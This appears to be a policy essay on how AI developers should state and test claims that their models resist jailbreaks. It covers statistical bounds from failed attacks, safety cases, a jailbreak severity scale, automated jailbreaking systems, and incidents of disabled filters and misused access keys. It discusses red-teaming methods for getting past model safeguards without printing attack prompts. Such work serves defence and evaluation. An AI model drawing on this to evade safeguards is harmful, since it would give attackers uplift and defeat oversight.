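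A company can also fail to notice that its safeguards are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic's staff read 92 transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But the company also concluded that other undiscovered gaps were more likely than it had thought, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also needs records to investigate misuse after the fact, so it has required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it says hurts its relations with them.

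Attackers who give up are even harder to count. A company's logs may show that a user asked for something dangerous, met a refusal and stopped, but not whether the user lost interest, switched to an open-weight model or was only curious. Refusal training may prevent a good deal of harm by making attackers give up without leaving evidence, so a list of successful attacks understates its usefulness.

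Even when a jailbreak clearly played a part in an attack, the harm might have happened anyway. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations could have used other software or hired help, though perhaps without reaching so many victims so quickly. Investigators can't measure how much the model helped, because they see only the attack and not what the same person would have done without the model.

None of the cases described here involved a biological or chemical attack. This could be because the safeguards work, or because very few people have both the wish and the laboratory skills to attempt one. As long as nobody knows how many people have tried, developers can't use the absence of such attacks to judge how well their safeguards would hold against someone who did.

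## What an honest safety claim should promise

A company that says its model "robustly refuses" harmful requests hasn't said which requests, which attackers, or how hard anyone tried to disprove the claim. If the claim means that no attack succeeds, it is almost certainly false, since AISI's experts have broken every system they have tested. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, commits the company to keeping its protections rigorous but adds that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

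A company can still make claims that are narrow enough for others to test.

### What the claim has to name

A safety claim should start by naming the harms it covers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations and biology. A model can be much easier to break in some areas than in others, so a company that has tested only biology requests shouldn't make claims about "harmful requests" in general.

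The claim should also describe the attacker's skill, access and budget, because safeguards that stop a novice may not stop a government laboratory. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) limit their example claim to novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They also assume that the attacker can only send prompts, because someone who can retrain the model can usually remove its refusals.

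Testing hours mean little unless we know what the testers could see and what they stood to gain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. If testers with that access fail, their failure is better evidence of robustness than that of testers who spent the same number of hours but saw only refusals.

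A jailbreak matters only as much as the uplift it gives, so the claim should include what an attacker would gain. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment in which some people use the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and others attempt it with only the tools they already have.

Companies should say separately how quickly they detect problems and how quickly they fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that the route had been open for several weeks. A promise to contain every breach within two hours of discovering it would not have covered those weeks. Companies often depend on outsiders to detect problems,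 but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

The claim also needs an end date. Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, for example, covers events only up to 15 July. A claim should lapse earlier if someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak or if the company changes the model or its safeguards. A new version can do worse than the old one, as Fable 5.1 did compared with Fable 5 in Franco's tests.

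### What a thousand failed attacks show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a large pool and none of them works. If a share p of the pool works, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05⁰·⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.3%.

If more than 0.3% of the attacks in the pool worked, a tester would see 1,000 straight failures less than one time in twenty. A tester who sees 1,000 straight failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the attacks work. For large samples, this upper limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of straight failures, so it takes about 300,000 to show that fewer than one attack in 100,000 would work.

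The techniques that Timm and colleagues used combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. If the 1,000 they tested at random were representative, a model that resisted all 1,000 could still be vulnerable to up to 0.3% of the rest, or about 300,000 jailbreaks.

The limit also applies only to attackers who pick at random from that pool. On Grok 4.5, an experienced attacker's combinations worked about twelve times as often as random ones. The calculation does not cover techniques outside the pool or attackers who adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI left out. It assumes the tester recognises every success. If the automated judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

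For Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, these results could replace "the model robustly refuses" with something like this:

> In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly combined jailbreaks on our service, and 500 more that an experienced attacker had put together. None obtained harmful answers to more than 75% of the test requests in any of five subjects: biological weapons, chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the jailbreaks in the pool that FAR.AI sampled at random would exceed that 75% threshold in any subject. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, or measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

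This wording reports a test accurately but doesn't commit the company to anything. To turn it into a promise, the company would have to add its own estimate of uplift and a commitment that others can check, for example:

> We will investigate any reported jailbreak within one day. If it gives serious help with these weapons or attacks, we will block it within a week or suspend access to the affected abilities. This claim lapses after three months, or sooner if we change the model or its safeguards.

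The deadlines here are only illustrations. How short they need to be depends on how quickly an attacker could use a jailbreak to do harm.

### A standard that can only expose weakness

FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but failing it guarantees "a lack of state-of-the-art security".

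Failing is stronger evidence than passing because a single easy, reliable jailbreak proves a weakness, while failed attempts can't rule one out, however many there are. Several companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, so a developer whose model fails can't claim that nobody knows how to prevent them.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gave Franco more than a thousand harmful answers. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse individual harmful requests.

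A developer can also train its model on the published list of techniques, which would make a pass less informative each year. FAR.AI plans to update the list and later add attacks that adapt. The test would still catch companies that have not even trained their models on the published techniques.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A company can't tell from a success rate or a number of hours alone whether its model is safe enough to release. A safety case is meant to connect such measurements to that decision through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts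 that the model could help and argues that safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep attackers off the service and any that keep the other safeguards working over time.
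3. Gather evidence, and have outsiders collect some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular retesting.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The institute also recommends showing this reasoning to outsiders. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, so a developer could follow all five steps and still accept weak evidence.

Clymer and colleagues, a team that includes AISI staff, show what a full case might look like. Their hypothetical developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm by helping novices. Threat experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the requested information, with any wording and in any order, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model without safeguards. The results give a curve for each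 red-teamer of how many requests the model fulfilled as they spent more time.

Testers who keep losing their accounts find fewer jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't ban them. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and counts the time needed to get a new account as part of their effort. If a separate team finds that getting a new account takes two days, the developer adds six days to the time recorded for a tester who would have lost three accounts. Clymer and colleagues also recommend paying testers for successful attacks and choosing people who hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might not want to delay a release.

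The next step turns time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Safeguards reduce R by using up some of the attacker's time. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day and needs a total time E(r) to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

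p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q),

where p₀ is the chance of success with the unprotected model and p₁ is the chance with the protected one. In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer.

For example, suppose that for each day of useful help, an attacker must spend two more days jailbreaking. An attacker who gives up after three months then gets only one month of help. The table uses invented figures for ten attempts a year.

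| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The unprotected model adds about 0.44 successful attacks a year to the 0.014 that would happen anyway, and the protected model adds about 0.09. The safeguards remove about four fifths of the added risk, although every attacker can eventually jailbreak the model. If the company's limit is 0.05 added attacks a year, it still shouldn't release the model.

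The estimate can quickly become outdated if someone posts a universal jailbreak that reduces E(r) almost to zero for everyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep its red team working after release, with money to buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A month would be soon enough in that case, though Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary.

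The method makes a company write down its assumptions, but many of the numbers have to come from expert judgement. Nobody knows how many people attempt a biological attack or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and suggest choosing pessimistic values, though they warn that too much pessimism would be "crying wolf". They also say the method suits slow projects better than harms an attacker can cause with a few requests, where a month's delay would be far too long.

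The argument also requires the safeguards to stay on. The biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months, and The Next Web reports that the faulty setting also turned off logging. About 50,000 people had access. Red-teamers could have attacked the ordinary protected service for years without discovering this.

### Grading a jailbreak after someone finds it

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company and the government need to decide how urgent it is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which grades each jailbreak on four axes.

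| Axis | What raises the score | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | It adds nothing to those tools |
| Breadth | It works on more targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

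The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is the Log4Shell flaw, which every scanner can now detect. Other AI models also count as existing tools. By this rule, the jailbreak in Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0, unless it also works on flaws that other models can't find.

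Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense when a company is deciding how quickly to respond, but it can hide a growing danger. If a careless rival releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets the company's model to find them will be rated less severe, even though attackers are now better off. A company should therefore report the total risk from its model as well as the risk it adds to what is already available. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, the blogger thezvi (2026) praises Anthropic for reporting both.

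The scale also distinguishes jailbreaks that help experts from those that help only novices, and it gives the top score for capability gain only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. Clymer and colleagues' example covers only novices. A jailbreak that lets thousands of novices run attacks any expert could already manage might score low on capability gain but still do a lot of damage.

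CJS would be most useful if companies attached deadlines to its levels. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but it has not said how long confirmation may take.

### What companies put in their risk reports

Anthropic's reports on biological and chemical misuse already contain several parts of a good claim. In May 2025, Anthropic named the attack that worried it most, a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a subject. Its February 2026 report lists seven kinds of protection, from classifiers to the security of the model's parameters. The report also includes evidence on how available such jailbreaks are and how Anthropic deals with them.

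The August 2026 report separates known weapons from new ones that could be far worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, it estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group attempts a new weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. If there are ten such groups, the combined risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi attributes to the report. thezvi argues that several of these figures are too low, and that even a 1 in 50 risk would be extremely important.

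Publishing such numbers lets outsiders challenge them. But the top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so a company could use the range to defend almost any decision. The chance that a group attempts a weapon also depends on politics and history, which red-teaming can't measure.

thezvi objects to Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who is stuck on one step might need only one answer. thezvi also notes that AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Cyberattacks are not among the report's core threats, although a cybersecurity jailbreak had led the government to suspend Fable 5 two months earlier.

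OpenAI's account of GPT-Red describes its attacker more precisely and gives exact success rates. However, this evidence could support only a narrow claim about prompt injection, not a claim about users who want help with a weapon.

### Companies that write their own yardsticks

In these reports, the company chooses the harms, the threshold and the test, then decides whether it has passed. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's rule on new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web reports that the rule now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

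A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. Some early thresholds were vague, and as thezvi acknowledges, a company that can never relax a rule has an incentive to write weak ones. But thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a rule whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons than they do now. A company could make such changes more credible by announcing them before it knows how its next model scores, and by reporting the result under both the old and new rules.

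Outside reviewers can find problems that a company misses or prefers not to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, the section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published.

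Standards written by outsiders, such as FAR.AI's, avoid the conflict of interest but still require judgement. FAR.AI also had to decide that 75% of requests was the right threshold and that 67 techniques were a fair sample.

### When programs do the jailbreaking

Estimates of the effort an attack takes are reliable only if attacks stay about as hard as they were in the test. Anthropic's own work suggests that they may not. Between April and September 2026, the company paid people for jailbreaks of its biological classifiers. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the system did at least as well as the best human entry, and in 23 it did better. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks or months.

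In the invented example above, the safeguards work because they take up days of the attacker's time. If a program jailbreaks the model overnight while the attacker does something else, E(r) falls towards zero, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.10 a year towards the unprotected model's 0.45. An attacker would still need a program that good and enough accounts to run it without getting banned. A company should therefore state how many queries, accounts and hours of human work an attack takes, and which automated tools its testers used.

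Automation also helps developers. If Anthropic can do months of testing in two days, it can test every new classifier before release and find many weaknesses ahead of attackers. But that comparison was with people in the bounty programme, not AISI's experts, so a classifier that survived the automated system might still fail against those experts. Claims about how much effort an attack takes should probably expire within months, and sooner if a much better attacking program becomes available.

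### Harms for which one success is too many

A company can tolerate some failures involving fraud or abusive letters and work on reducing them, but the expected damage from a pandemic can be intolerable even when the probability is tiny. According to thezvi, Anthropic calculates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year. A 0.01% chance would still mean billions.

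Testing can't establish such low probabilities directly. It would take about three million attempts, all of them failures, to show that fewer than one in a million attacks from a given pool would work, and the next attacker may use a method from outside the pool. The safety case therefore has to rely on the other obstacles an attacker faces, such as laboratory skill, materials and the risk of arrest. If the model becomes good enough to remove some of these obstacles, the same jailbreak rate becomes more dangerous.

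For abilities like these, a company may have to restrict access or withhold the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and the AI Safety Newsletter reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does the same if it can't repair its safeguards in time. A company that restricts access can make promises about who can use the model, how it verified their identity, and how quickly it can cut them off, which are easier to check than a promise that the model resists jailbreaks.

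Restriction has its own weaknesses. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview got past an access control rather than a refusal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors. Restriction takes useful abilities away from honest people too, as Moussouris complained on behalf of defenders who don't qualify for Mythos 5. That loss is easier to justify for the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe than for ordinary programming or biology lessons.

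Developers can't apply any of these controls to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their safety case, but mention that one could instead argue that an open-weight model might make society safer overall, for example by helping defenders fix software. That would be hard to prove for a model that could help a novice start a pandemic.

The developer of an open-weight model should base its claim on what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. The developer could retrain the model to comply with every request, give it web search and other tools, and measure how much it helps people with the dangerous task. If it helps only a little, perhaps because the developer filtered the pretraining data, the developer can make an inability case. That case could still fail later if someone finds a better way to retrain the model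 or teaches it the missing knowledge, and by then the developer can't take the model back. If the model already helps enough to make a catastrophe more likely, the developer shouldn't release the parameters.
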